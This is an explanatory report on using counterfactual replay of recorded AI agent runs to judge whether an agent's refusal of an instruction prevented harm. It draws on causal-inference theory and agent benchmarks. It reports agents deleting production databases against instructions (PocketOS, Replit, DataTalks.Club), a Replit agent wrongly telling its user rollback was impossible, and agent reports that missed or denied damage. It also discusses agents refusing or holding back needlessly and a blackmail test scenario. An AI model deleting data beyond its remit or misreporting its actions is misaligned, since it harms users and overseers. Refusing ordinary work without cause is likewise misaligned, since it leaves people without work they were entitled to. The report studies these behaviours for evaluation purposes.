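# Counterfactual replay of AI agent episodes to judge whether a departure from instructions prevented harm

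## The outcome that a departure from instructions leaves unseen

Counterfactual replay is a way to find out what would have happened if an AI agent had acted differently. An investigator restores a recorded run to an earlier state, changes one thing, and lets the run continue. This report considers its use in cases where an agent did not follow an instruction, nothing bad happened, and the people responsible want to know whether following it would have caused harm.

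A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing replies. The model receives an instruction and a list of tools for actions such as listing files, querying a database or sending an email. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software executes it. The model receives the result as text and picks its next action. This loop repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches its step limit. One such run is called an episode, or trajectory, and its log contains the agent's actions and the observations that came back.

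A departure is an action or omission by which an agent does not follow an instruction or procedure that applies to it. Many departures are plain errors. Others happen because the agent has met something the instruction's author did not foresee, and some researchers want agents to get better at this second kind. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) takes the guide dog as a model: trainers teach it to refuse the command to go forward when a car is near. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe. It adds that the machine has to give reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to override some refusals, because the machine will sometimes be wrong.

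When an AI agent refuses an instruction, its stated reason is a prediction about what obeying would have led to. It is hard to find out whether the prediction was wrong, because the refusal prevents anyone from observing that outcome.

### An agent that skips a storage volume

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its servers, and someone tells the agent to delete every storage volume (a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider) tagged "temporary". Partway through the list, the agent generates text saying that one volume may hold the only copy of some customer records. It skips that volume, deletes the rest, and reports what it did and why.

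In this example, harm means that customer records are unavailable for more than an hour. Either choice can cause this. Deleting the volume may lose the records, and keeping it may let the disk fill up, which stops the service.

Now suppose that a quiet week follows. It is tempting to credit the agent with a rescue, but the log would look the same in every one of these cases:

| What was true at the time | What deletion would have led to | What skipping the volume achieved |
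|---|---|---|
| The volume held the only copy | Permanent loss of the records | It averted harm |
| A backup existed, and staff could restore it in 20 minutes | A short interruption | It averted no harm, by the one-hour rule |
| A colleague was about to check the deletions and would have reversed this one | A short interruption | The same |
| The agent misread the volume, which held old test data | More free space | It averted nothing and brought the disk closer to full |

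Whether a departure from instructions prevents harm can depend on whether the system can undo the action. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) report an experiment with obedient agents, small open-weight models told to tidy a shop's database. One prompt named the five tables that the application used and told the agent to remove anything else. The list left out a full backup copy of the orders. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite with their default settings, the agents lost protected rows in 81% to 83% of trials of this task. On Cassandra and ClickHouse they lost none permanently, because those two can undo a dropped table. An agent that left the backup in place would therefore have prevented a permanent loss on MySQL and none on Cassandra, though it could have given the same explanation word for word in both cases.

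Two details of that experiment make the judgement even harder. The researchers tried the undo within seconds of the mistake, but ClickHouse allows it for only eight minutes by default, so a drop noticed the next morning would have been permanent. Also, in 154 trials of the task, the agent lost only the backup and the original orders remained intact. Losing a backup harms nobody unless the original is later lost or damaged, which may happen after months or never.

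In real incidents too, an agent's log may not show how much harm an action would cause. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the volume that held the company's production database at the cloud provider Railway, without being told to. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), the founder first understood from Railway that the data and its backups were beyond recovery, but Railway later restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports Railway's explanation. Customers who deleted a volume through the web dashboard could reverse the deletion for 48 hours, but deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway also kept offsite disaster backups for all customers, whether or not they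 had asked for any, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface. An agent that declined to delete a Railway volume in March 2026 and one that declined in May could therefore have left identical logs, with very different amounts of harm at stake.

An agent can also be wrong about what is recoverable. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit departed from instructions by deleting a user's production database during a code freeze he had declared. It told him that a rollback would not work, but he then got the data back (Fortune, 2025). How much harm there was also depends on how harm is defined. Kaya and colleagues recount a case from February 2026 in which an agent destroyed the production database of DataTalks.Club, and the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support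 staff held internally. Under the one-hour rule this was a lot of harm, though someone who counts only permanent loss would find little.

### Why the rest of the log is no substitute

To reconstruct what would have happened had the agent followed its instructions, an analyst might change only the entry in the record where it departed from them. *MasDrift*, a test of whether teams of agents stay within their authorization, includes a calculation of this type. It takes finished runs, marks as blocked the calls for which a safety gate had asked for confirmation, and recomputes the scores. *MasDrift* (2026) describes the result as a conservative bound because the agent never gets a chance to replan after the refusal.

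An agent can start to replan almost immediately. In an experiment with a web-browsing agent, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action the agent had chosen at the first step and ran the model again. One step later, the original run and the rerun made the same choice in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. Some of that disagreement may be chance, since a model can act differently on two runs even when nothing changes. Still, the original run was a poor guide to what happened in the rerun. In the storage example, everything recorded after the agent skipped the volume describes a system in which the volume still exists.

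*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that someone who reads a finished transcript and names the cause of a failure cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. The paper proposes freezing the episode at a point where it can still run, changing only the thing that the explanation names, and letting it continue. The paper is about failures, but the argument also applies to successes. "The records are safe because the agent skipped the volume" is a causal claim too, and a week without problems is weak evidence for it.

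### Restore, comply, continue, compare

The proposal needs a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the systems the agent works with, so that deletions don't affect the real ones. It also needs a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the environment, the agent's context (the instructions, past actions and results available to the model) and its remaining budget, from which an episode can resume. The replay has four steps. First, the investigator restores the episode in the sandbox to the moment before the agent skipped the volume. Second, in forced compliance, the agent carries out the deletion it originally declined. Third, the episode continues to its end or to a fixed horizon, with the agent again choosing its own actions. Fourth, the investigator compares the harm in this compliance branch with the harm in a departure branch, which starts from the same snapshot and repeats the original decision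 to skip. The averted harm is the harm in the compliance branch minus the harm in the departure branch, so it is negative if the departure made things worse.

For the storage volume, the replay has to run long enough for somebody to need the records and for the disk to fill. The sandbox also has to include whatever would have determined the real outcome, such as the backup, the provider's grace period and the colleague who checks deletions. This is hard to do. At PocketOS, the customer did not know that a usable backup existed, so a sandbox built from the customer's knowledge would have shown a permanent loss, when the real loss lasted days at most.

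### What scoring rules do with a departure

Replaying episodes is useful in practice because people choose, train and trust agents based on reliability figures, and whoever calculates those figures has to decide how to count departures from instructions.

The simplest rule counts every departure as an error. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that broadly follows this rule. It extracts rules from an agent's instructions and lowers the log's score for each violation. In the paper's main example, an airline agent correctly cancels two duplicate bookings. A benchmark that checks only the result gives it full marks, but AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent never checked that the cancellations had gone through. That deduction is reasonable, because tool calls can fail silently and an agent that skips its checks will eventually miss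 a failure, even if nothing went wrong this time. But the same rule would also penalize the operations agent for not deleting the volume, whatever the volume held, so a developer who selected agents by this score would favor ones that delete.

Taking the agent's word for it creates the opposite problem. An agent that reports possible customer records on every volume would earn credit each time, while the disk fills. Agents' reports are not dependable even about what the agents have just done. Kaya and colleagues found no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials in which an agent caused it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change. A claim about what would have happened otherwise is harder to get right, and nobody can check it against the state of the database.

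Benchmark designers avoid the difficulty by building the tasks themselves and fixing the right answer in advance. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best of the 17 models tested handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, which suggests that agents in the first half of 2026 were often wrong about when to hold back. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there was a clear safe way to finish the task. A company that finds a skipped volume in its own logs has no predetermined right answer, and replay is an attempt to work one out afterwards.

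### What existing replay systems are for

Restoring an agent's episode and rerunning it is an established technique, but researchers have mostly developed it for other purposes, most commonly to find the step that made a run fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that can force a chosen action at one step and rerun the agent from there many times to see how the distribution of outcomes changes. Reruns remain rare even in failure analysis. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers in the field. One coder found a single paper that restored a runnable intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three.

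*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses replay to train agents, and *AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent return to a mid-task checkpoint and try again. One of the methods in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) executes a proposed action in a separate copy of the current state before the live system accepts it. This comes close to testing what would happen if the agent obeyed, but it checks only the immediate result of one action and does not follow events for a week. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of safe refusal, does the reverse by replacing an unsafe action with a safer one. In one episode, the agent tried to share a confidential report without approval, and the benchmark substitutes a request for approval.

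The most similar work is *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark set in the simulated back office of an online retailer. The software restores a run to the state before a chosen step, replaces one action, and lets the same agent continue five times. It then repeats this with the agent's original action and calculates the difference in success rates. In 62 failed runs, the single-action replacements proposed by the best model raised the success rate by 51 percentage points.

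A second part of the benchmark comes closer to distinguishing useful from useless caution. A supervising model watches a run and may replace one action before an irreversible step such as a refund, without knowing how the run will end. Canale and Soulis included 25 runs that were on course to succeed, to measure the effect of needless interventions. Each of the five supervisors intervened in between one and eight of these runs, and the average effect was close to zero, so false alarms did little damage in this setting. This method judges an override by its consequences, as the storage example requires. But the supervisor overrides the agent's own choice rather than a human instruction, and the benchmark measures whether the task succeeded, not whether anyone was harmed.

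A brief search of the preprint literature, up to December 2026, found no study that takes a set of well-meant departures from instructions, replays each with the agent forced to comply, and measures the harm that follows, though a wider search might find one. Until someone finds or runs such a study, there is no measurement of how often an agent that holds back in good faith prevents harm.

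## What it means for a departure to have averted harm

Statisticians would describe averted harm as the difference between two potential outcomes. A potential outcome is the result that would follow from a given action, whether or not anyone takes it. The two that matter here are H(comply), the harm if the agent obeys the instruction, and H(depart), the harm if it does not:

averted harm = H(comply) − H(depart)

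Under the one-hour rule from the storage example, each term is 1 if customer records are unavailable for more than an hour, and 0 otherwise. If the volume held the only copy of the records and the disk had plenty of room, not deleting it averted one harm. If the volume held old test data and the disk then filled up, the figure is −1, because the agent caused an outage that deletion would have avoided. An investigator could apply the same subtraction to hours of outage or money lost.

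The live system produces only one of the two outcomes being compared. Dawid and Senn (2023) make this point about medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same patient, so the effect on that patient stays unobservable even after the outcome is known. Replay partly solves this problem because an investigator can run both branches from one snapshot in a sandbox. One run of each branch would be enough if nothing in the system happened by chance. But a language model usually picks its actions partly at random, customers ask for their records at unpredictable times, and a colleague may or may not look at the deletions, so two runs of the same branch can end differently.

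### The average and the single episode

Suppose an investigator runs many continuations, and harm follows in 60% of the compliance runs and 20% of the departure runs. On average, departing lowered the chance of harm by 40 percentage points. An experiment can estimate an average like this as precisely as the number of reruns allows.

"Skipping the volume saved the records" is a claim about one episode, though, and the average does not settle it. Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, sorts patients into four types, according to whether they would survive with a treatment and without it. The same sorting works for episodes, with the departure in place of the treatment. Here are two ways in which 100 episodes could divide among the types:

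| Type of episode (Peña's name for it) | If departures never backfire | If they backfire as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harm whether the agent complies or departs ("doomed") | 20 | 0 |
| Harm only if the agent complies ("causal") | 40 | 60 |
| Harm only if the agent departs ("preventive") | 0 | 20 |
| No harm either way ("immune") | 40 | 20 |

In both columns, compliance leads to harm in 60 episodes and departure in 20, so both fit the replay results equally well. The average effect is the share of episodes that the departure helped minus the share that it hurt, which is 40 in both columns (40 − 0 and 60 − 20).

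Two treatments can have the same recovery rate even though only one of them kills patients who would otherwise have lived. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but half of those killed by the allergic reaction, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment. Similarly, two agents could each cut the rate of harm from 60% to 20%, one without ever causing an outage and the other by causing many outages and preventing even more. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. It defines the harm rate at each step as the share of individuals who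 do worse under the action that is better on average, and notes that this share can be large.

Someone who minds causing harm more than failing to prevent it will value the first column more than the second. In one example, Peña weights each patient the treatment saves at 1 and each patient it kills at 1.5. With those weights, the departures are worth 40 in the first column and 60 − 30 = 30 in the second.

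### The chance that compliance would have caused harm

In the storage example, the investigator also knows that the real episode ended without harm. That rules out the episodes in which departing leads to harm and leaves 80 of the 100. The investigator still needs to find out how many of those 80 would have led to harm if the agent had complied.

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study this quantity as the "probability of necessity". It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some event, given that both occurred. Here the event is the departure and the outcome is the absence of harm.

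Compliance leads to harm in 60 episodes. Departing also leads to harm in at most 20 of these, so in at least 40, only compliance does. Those 40 are among the 80 episodes that end well after a departure, so the lower limit is 40/80, or 50%. The probability is highest if only compliance leads to harm in all 60, which gives an upper limit of 60/80, or 75%.

In general, if harm follows in a share c of compliance runs and a share d of departure runs, the probability of necessity (PN) satisfies

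max(0, c − d) / (1 − d) ≤ PN ≤ min(c, 1 − d) / (1 − d)

Tian and Pearl prove that these limits are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without a further assumption. The formula assumes no confounding, which for a replay means that the real episode has to resemble a typical run of the departure branch. Starting both branches from one snapshot helps, but the limits may be wrong if the sandbox leaves out something that affected the real outcome.

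If departures never backfire, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, the probability is exactly 50%, the lower limit. Backfires would raise the probability because the average is fixed at 40 points, so each departure that backfires must be offset by another that prevented harm. The assumption is false in the storage example, where keeping the volume can fill the disk.

The lower limit depends only on how many times more likely the good outcome is with the event than without it, and it exceeds 50% when that ratio exceeds two. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often used a ratio above two as a criterion for legal responsibility, in keeping with the "more probable than not" standard. In the example, an episode ends well 80% of the time after a departure and 40% of the time after compliance, so the ratio is exactly two. Evaluators must decide separately how high the probability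 should be for a departure to count as a save.

### Why further replays leave the range as wide

A thousand more continuations would make the 60% and the 20% more precise, but the range would still run from about 50% to about 75%. Each continuation follows only one branch. With fresh randomness, meaning chance events drawn anew for each run, a compliance run that ends badly doesn't show how a departure would have gone under the same chance events. The investigator learns how often each branch ends in harm, but not how often both would have. Dawid and Senn show that one number in the joint table remains undetermined whatever the experiment finds.

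Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from online experiments in which half of users click on a link under the old design and half click on it under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that even infinite data cannot distinguish between such cases unless the outcome under one of the options is certain for each group of similar users. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) repeats the result for randomized trials.

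Dawid and Senn remark that certainty of this kind is very unusual in medicine, but it may be more common in software. If deletion always destroys the only copy, harm follows in 100% of compliance runs, and both limits rise to 100%. If the disk is so large that skipping the volume never causes trouble, d is zero, and both limits equal the compliance rate of 60%.

Better knowledge of the circumstances also helps. Suppose that the colleague who checks deletions is on duty half the time. With the colleague on duty, harm follows in 20% of runs in either branch. With the colleague away, it follows in every compliance run and in 20% of departure runs. The overall rates are still 60% and 20%, but the limits change:

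| What the investigator knows about the real episode | Chance that compliance would have caused harm |
|---|---|
| Only the overall rates | 50% to 75% |
| The rates for each situation, but not which one applied | 50% to 62.5% |
| The colleague was on duty | 0% to 25% |
| The colleague was away | 100% |

This works only if the departure does not influence the circumstance in question. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes an optimization method that can use several pieces of partial knowledge at once, including data on the intermediate steps between an action and its outcome. Replay also allows shared randomness, in which both branches use the same chance events.

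Some researchers doubt that the range contains a true figure. Dawid and Senn argue that it makes sense to talk about the outcome a patient would have had only if the present state of the world fully determines the future, and that even then nobody has the information to use the idea. Judea Pearl holds that unmeasured facts settle the outcome, so the figure exists but we don't know it. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) proposes a compromise in which the two potential outcomes are independent if the model includes every real cause and some chance remains. The good outcome after the departure is then no evidence of what would have happened under compliance, so the answer in the example is the plain compliance rate, 60%.

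Beckers considers computer programs a good case for this reasoning, because people built them and can know all the causes at work. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers applies it to language models. The software that runs them usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic generator, but Beckers regards this as an implementation detail that we should ignore.

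The 60% figure is less reliable for the storage example as a whole. In a busy week, customers might ask for their records sooner and the disk might fill faster, so harm would tend to occur in both branches together. Unless the model includes how busy the week was, the outcomes are not independent, and the true figure would be closer to 50%.

### Choosing what to compare with

So far the comparison has been with compliance. Richens and colleagues build on the counterfactual comparative account, a philosophical definition on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they require the investigator to name a default action for comparison. The harm of an action is then the expected amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counting only the cases in which the default would have been better. Its benefit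 is the expected amount by which the person is better off under the action, counting only the cases in which the action is better. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the average difference between the two actions. With compliance as the default, the departures in the example have a benefit of 40 to 60 points and a harm of 0 to 20, and the difference is always 40.

The choice of default can reverse the verdict. Suppose the agent could have paused to ask the volume's owner, who usually answers in time and knows about any backup, and that harm follows in 5% of runs where the agent asks.

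| Default action | Harm under the default | Harm after skipping the volume | Average harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume as instructed | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Do nothing about the volume | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Ask the owner and wait | 5% | 20% | −15 points |

The agent did the same thing in every row. The middle row is zero because skipping the volume is the same as doing nothing about it, so the two outcomes being compared are identical.

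Richens and colleagues give examples of how to pick the default, but no general rule. If clinical guidelines require a treatment and a doctor withholds it, the natural comparison is with giving the treatment. If a passer-by with no duty of care fails to treat the same patient, the natural comparison is with no treatment, so the passer-by has done no harm. When the question is whether an instruction was dangerous, the default should be compliance, and "averted harm" without qualification here means harm averted compared with compliance. If the agent could have asked someone, a company that wants to know whether the agent acted well should also run a third branch in which it asks, because a departure can be better than following a bad instruction and still be worse than sending the owner a short message.

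*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a standard for how well off a person should be. Its two main conditions for harm are that the person ends up below the standard and that the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. A three-hour outage falls below the standard for customers whose contract promises access within an hour, but not for those whose contract allows a day of downtime, so deleting the volume would not have harmed the second group.

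Beckers and colleagues use a test for causation that lets the investigator change the action while holding some facts of the real episode fixed. They define "strict harm", which also requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. Its design gives the driver 10 seconds to take over, but it will hit the obstacle in 8, so it steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to carry on and crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because the crash would have been worse. Bob replies that it should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an available action, the car did strictly harm him. Much as in the storage example, the verdict depends on whether asking a human is one of the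 available actions.

### Cases that are hard to score

**A later safeguard would have caught the error.** If a colleague would certainly have reversed the deletion within the hour, the departure averted no harm, because the records were safe either way. Many people will still feel that the agent did something useful. In a standard philosophical example with the same structure, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died without the heart attack, yet the heart attack plainly killed him. Beckers and colleagues count it as a cause of his death by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. In the storage volume case, the same method holds fixed that the colleague reversed nothing, so the agent's departure counts as a cause of the records' survival.

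Richens and colleagues can reach a similar result with what they call path-specific harm, which leaves out effects that run through other people's reactions. In a sandbox, this amounts to running the compliance branch twice, once with the colleague's check on and once with it off. Comparing the departure with the first run shows what the departure changed, while the second run shows how dangerous the instruction was in itself. Suppose that compliance leads to harm in 60% of runs without the check, and that the check prevents three quarters of these cases, lowering the rate to 15%. If skipping the volume leads to harm in 20% of runs, the departure raised the rate of harm by five percentage points, even though the instruction was dangerous. An investigator who wants to credit the agent for what it changed should leave the check on.

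A departure can avert one harm and cause another. Suppose deleting the volume would have left one customer without records for three days, but skipping it filled the disk and cut off 200 customers for two hours each. Compliance would have caused 72 customer-hours of outage and the departure caused 400, so the averted harm is −328. But the longest outage for any customer fell from 72 hours to two, so departing was much better by that measure. Beckers and colleagues doubt that one should always add up harms to different people, and a single total hides the choice of how to combine them. It is safer to record harms separately by type and person, and to subtract the harm under departure from the harm under compliance in each case before combining the results.

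The same paper discusses a rescuer who pulls a drowning woman out of a river and breaks her arm. Whether the rescue harmed her depends on whether the rescuer could have saved her without breaking the arm, and on whether the standard is an unhurt swimmer or just a living one. The same two questions apply to the agent. If it could have skipped the volume and also freed space elsewhere, the full disk is a fair criticism of how it departed from its instructions. If it could not, keeping the records meant letting the disk fill.

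**The departure only delays the harm.** The agent skips the volume on Monday, and on Friday a cleanup script deletes it anyway. If the replay stops on Wednesday, the departure counts as averting a loss. If it runs until the following Monday, the yes-or-no rule gives zero, because the records are gone in both branches. Counting hours of lost access gives a more sensible answer. Over that week, customers lose 168 hours in the compliance branch and 72 in the departure branch, so the departure averted 96. Beckers and colleagues mention a related device, a separate variable for each point in time. For a replay, this would mean reporting averted harm at several horizons instead of one. Delay can also help by giving people time to copy the records, but the replay captures this only if the sandbox includes someone who might do so.

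**Two agents would each have refused.** Suppose one agent plans deletions and another executes them. The planner refuses to pass the volume on for deletion, and the executor would have refused to delete it. If the investigator forces only the planner to comply, the executor refuses, the records survive, and the planner's averted harm is zero. The records are lost only if the investigator forces both to comply. Refusing still made a difference, because the two agents' dispositions to refuse together prevented the loss.

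The opposite problem arises if both agents have permission to delete the volume, both are told to delete it, and both refuse. Forcing either one to comply in a replay destroys the records, so each refusal, replayed separately, counts as averting one harm. Adding the two figures gives two averted harms, although only one was averted. For teams of agents, an investigator therefore needs to replay the refusals together as well as separately, and should not add up the separate figures.

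### Objections to comparing branches

Dawid and Senn think that claims about single cases are unnecessary and even dangerous. They argue that a doctor who always picks the treatment with the best average result for patients like this one will save the most people, so any rule that leads to different choices will save fewer. Pearl and Scott Mueller replied to similar arguments with an example in which a treatment cuts men's death rate by 28 percentage points on average but kills some men who would otherwise have lived. They argued that only counterfactual reasoning could reveal this. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reanalyzed the example by dividing the men according to whether they would have chosen the treatment for themselves. Among those who would not have, the treatment raised the death rate by 70 percentage points, so an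 ordinary average within that group revealed the same harm. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that the two approaches always agree on whether the data show harm when both use the same data.

This suggests that a company can use averages to decide what its agents should do next time, as long as it breaks them down by circumstances. It needs the probability of necessity only to say that a particular departure prevented a particular loss.

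Another objection to comparing outcomes is that it excuses too much. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. On a simple comparison, the drone did no harm, which is hard to accept. Richens and colleagues would answer by leaving out the path that runs through the rebels. Beckers and colleagues object that analysts could then choose paths to get the answer they want. Richens and colleagues respond that medical researchers also have to choose a comparison treatment and which effects to include, and that they can't get those choices from a definition. Both sides have a point, and the practical remedy is to choose the default and decide how to treat safeguards before running the replay.

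The two groups also disagree about defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a standard drug and sets off a rare allergic reaction. If the default is standard practice, the doctor followed it, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline and does not imply moral approval, so one can find the harm by comparing the prescription with giving no drug. They offer a counterexample to the definition of Beckers and colleagues, in which a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier, but a different one would have shot him if the officer had attempted a rescue. The definition finds that the officer harmed the soldier, who would have died in any case, because it holds fixed the fact that this other sharpshooter did not fire. This is a serious drawback for measuring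 averted harm, because an investigator who may hold any fact fixed could credit an agent with preventing a loss that would not have happened anyway.

The comparison can also reward luck, because it measures a decision's consequences rather than its quality. An agent that skips a volume because it misread the name may avert a real loss. If there was a backup the agent couldn't see, skipping the volume averts nothing, even if the agent had excellent reasons. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an agent expects according to its own internal model of the world. Expected harm helps in judging the quality of a decision and how far to trust the agent, but a company that also needs to know the consequences has to measure averted harm separately.

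The most sweeping objection comes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, who considers harm a jumbled notion and would replace it with clearer concepts. Beckers and colleagues reply that laws and regulations for autonomous systems depend on the word, so somebody has to define it. Replay can avoid much of this dispute because it needs only an outcome check, which is a rule or program that determines from the final state of an episode whether harm occurred and how much. For example, a rule could count "records unavailable for more than an hour" as harm. A philosopher may deny that every such outage is a harm, but two investigators who apply the rule to the same final state will get the same answer.

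## Making the agent comply in the rerun

An agent that declined to delete a volume will probably decline again if an investigator restores the episode and lets it choose freely. To measure H(comply), the investigator has to make the agent comply. Different ways of doing this can give different figures for the same departure.

### Four kinds of forced compliance

The simplest method is to replace one action, as Canale and Soulis do. The investigator puts a delete command in place of the agent's decision to skip, and the agent then continues without further intervention. The replay shows what would have changed if this agent had acted differently once.

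A stricter method enforces the instruction for the rest of the episode. A program checks every later action and blocks or replaces any that violates the instruction, such as a command to restore the deleted volume. The rerun then shows what happens when the instruction is followed to the end.

The investigator can instead reword the instruction so that the agent complies by its own choice, for example by adding that it should delete volumes even if they seem to hold customer data. This shows what the same agent would have done with a firmer instruction. But the new wording can affect later decisions too, because the agent may check every later volume less carefully.

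Another option is to hand the episode to a more obedient model, which Shah's software supports along with forcing an action and editing the context. The replay then shows what would have happened if a different agent had taken over at that moment. That helps a company choose between two agents, but the result reflects every difference between them, not just their willingness to delete this volume.

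Suppose the provider lets customers restore a deleted volume for 48 hours. As before, harm follows in 20% of runs if the agent skips the volume, and in 60% if it deletes the volume and leaves it deleted. If it restores the volume within minutes, the risk goes back to 20%. With some further invented figures, the four methods compare as follows:

| How the investigator forces compliance | What the agent does next | Harm in the compliance branch | Average harm averted |
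|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one action | Restores the volume in half of the runs | 40% | 20 points |
| Hold the agent to the instruction | Leaves the volume deleted | 60% | 40 points |
| Reword the instruction | Leaves it deleted and omits the customer records from its report, so staff react later | 70% | 50 points |
| Use a more obedient model | Also deletes a second volume that the original agent would have skipped | 75% | 55 points |

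The departure is the same in every row. The 55 points overstate how much harm it prevented, because they include some harm from the second volume.

Whatever the method, the agent's history has to match the state of the sandbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing only the history measures the effect of what the agent reads, with the world held fixed. If the log reports a deletion but the volume still exists, the agent may find it in the next listing and report a fault that the investigator created. To force compliance, the investigator therefore has to delete the volume in the sandbox and show the agent the storage system's real reply. Rewording the instruction has a similar weakness, since the agent took its earlier steps in response to the original wording. It may be more natural to add a message at the point of departure in which the user confirms that this volume should be deleted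 too, as a user might have done if the agent had asked.

The forced action should also carry out the instruction itself, not a step towards it. When GPT-6.1 Sol supervised live runs for Canale and Soulis, 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something. These interventions raised the success rate by 31 percentage points, compared with 45 for the corrections the same model proposed after seeing the whole run. Canale and Soulis note that an early read leaves the later decision to the agent, which can repeat its mistake. Similarly, if an investigator only forces the agent to inspect the volume, the agent can still skip it.

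Adding a sentence to the agent's reasoning and letting it reach the conclusion itself, which may seem a gentler method, works less reliably when the agent was confident in its original action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this on a grid-movement task, using a sentence that called the model's second-choice move correct. The model's preference switched in every case where it had given its original move a probability below 70%, but in only 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. An investigator who relied on this method would fail to get a compliant rerun for many of the departures that the agent was surest about.

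The origin of an inserted sentence also matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave models a fictional scenario with an opportunity for blackmail and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models had little effect. The researchers also reran the model's own reasoning from the same point and picked sentences it produced that had the desired meaning. Inserting these had much larger effects and in some settings eliminated the blackmail.

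One option is to restart the agent from the snapshot many times and keep the runs in which it deletes the volume unprompted, so that its reasoning fits its action. However, an agent that complies once in 20 tries needs about 20 restarts for each usable run, and one that never complies provides none. The kept runs may also be those in which the agent overlooked the warning signs. They show how this agent might come to obey, but not what happens when an agent sees the danger and obeys anyway.

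### When an instruction allows several actions

An instruction to delete all temporary volumes does not say in what order to delete them or whether to make a copy first, and such details can change the result. In one failed run from Canale and Soulis, the agent had not sent a customer a complete email about late-delivery compensation. Nine models each proposed a replacement email. The agent succeeded in all five continuations with seven of these emails, and in four of five with each of the other two. Three models instead changed the run nine steps earlier by having the agent look up an order. The agent succeeded in three of five continuations after looking up one order, and in one of five after looking up another.

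Suppose harm follows in 60% of runs if the agent deletes the volume at once, in 40% if it deletes it last, which gives the owner time to object, and in 10% if it copies it first. Skipping the volume leads to harm in 20% of runs. The averted harm is then 40, 20 or −10 percentage points, depending on which compliant action the rerun uses. An investigator who chooses that action after seeing these figures can therefore decide whether skipping the volume counts as preventing harm.

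The investigator can avoid this by stating in advance a distribution over compliant actions and averaging over it. If obedient runs delete at once 70% of the time, leave the volume until last 20% of the time and copy it first 10% of the time, harm follows in 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 10 = 51% of them. The averted harm is then 31 points, whereas equal weights would give about 17. The weights could come from the agent's own compliant runs, from a more obedient model, or from records of how staff carry out the same instruction. Staff records seem best if the question is what the instruction normally leads to.

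*CausalFlow* (2026), a method for explaining failures, instead tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one turns failure into success. This makes sense for debugging, because a developer needs only one repair that works. But if the same rule were used to test whether obedience would have caused harm, it would credit the agent with preventing harm far too often. If a compliant action leads to harm in 10% of runs, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will be harmful.

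Average harm across compliant actions can hide a safe way to obey. If the agent could have copied the records and then deleted the volume, it had no need to refuse, even if most people would have deleted the volume at once and lost the records. It is therefore best to report the harm for each compliant action as well as the average. Someone also has to decide what counts as compliance. Copying the records to other storage first is compatible with an instruction meant to free up disk space, but not with one meant to erase personal data.

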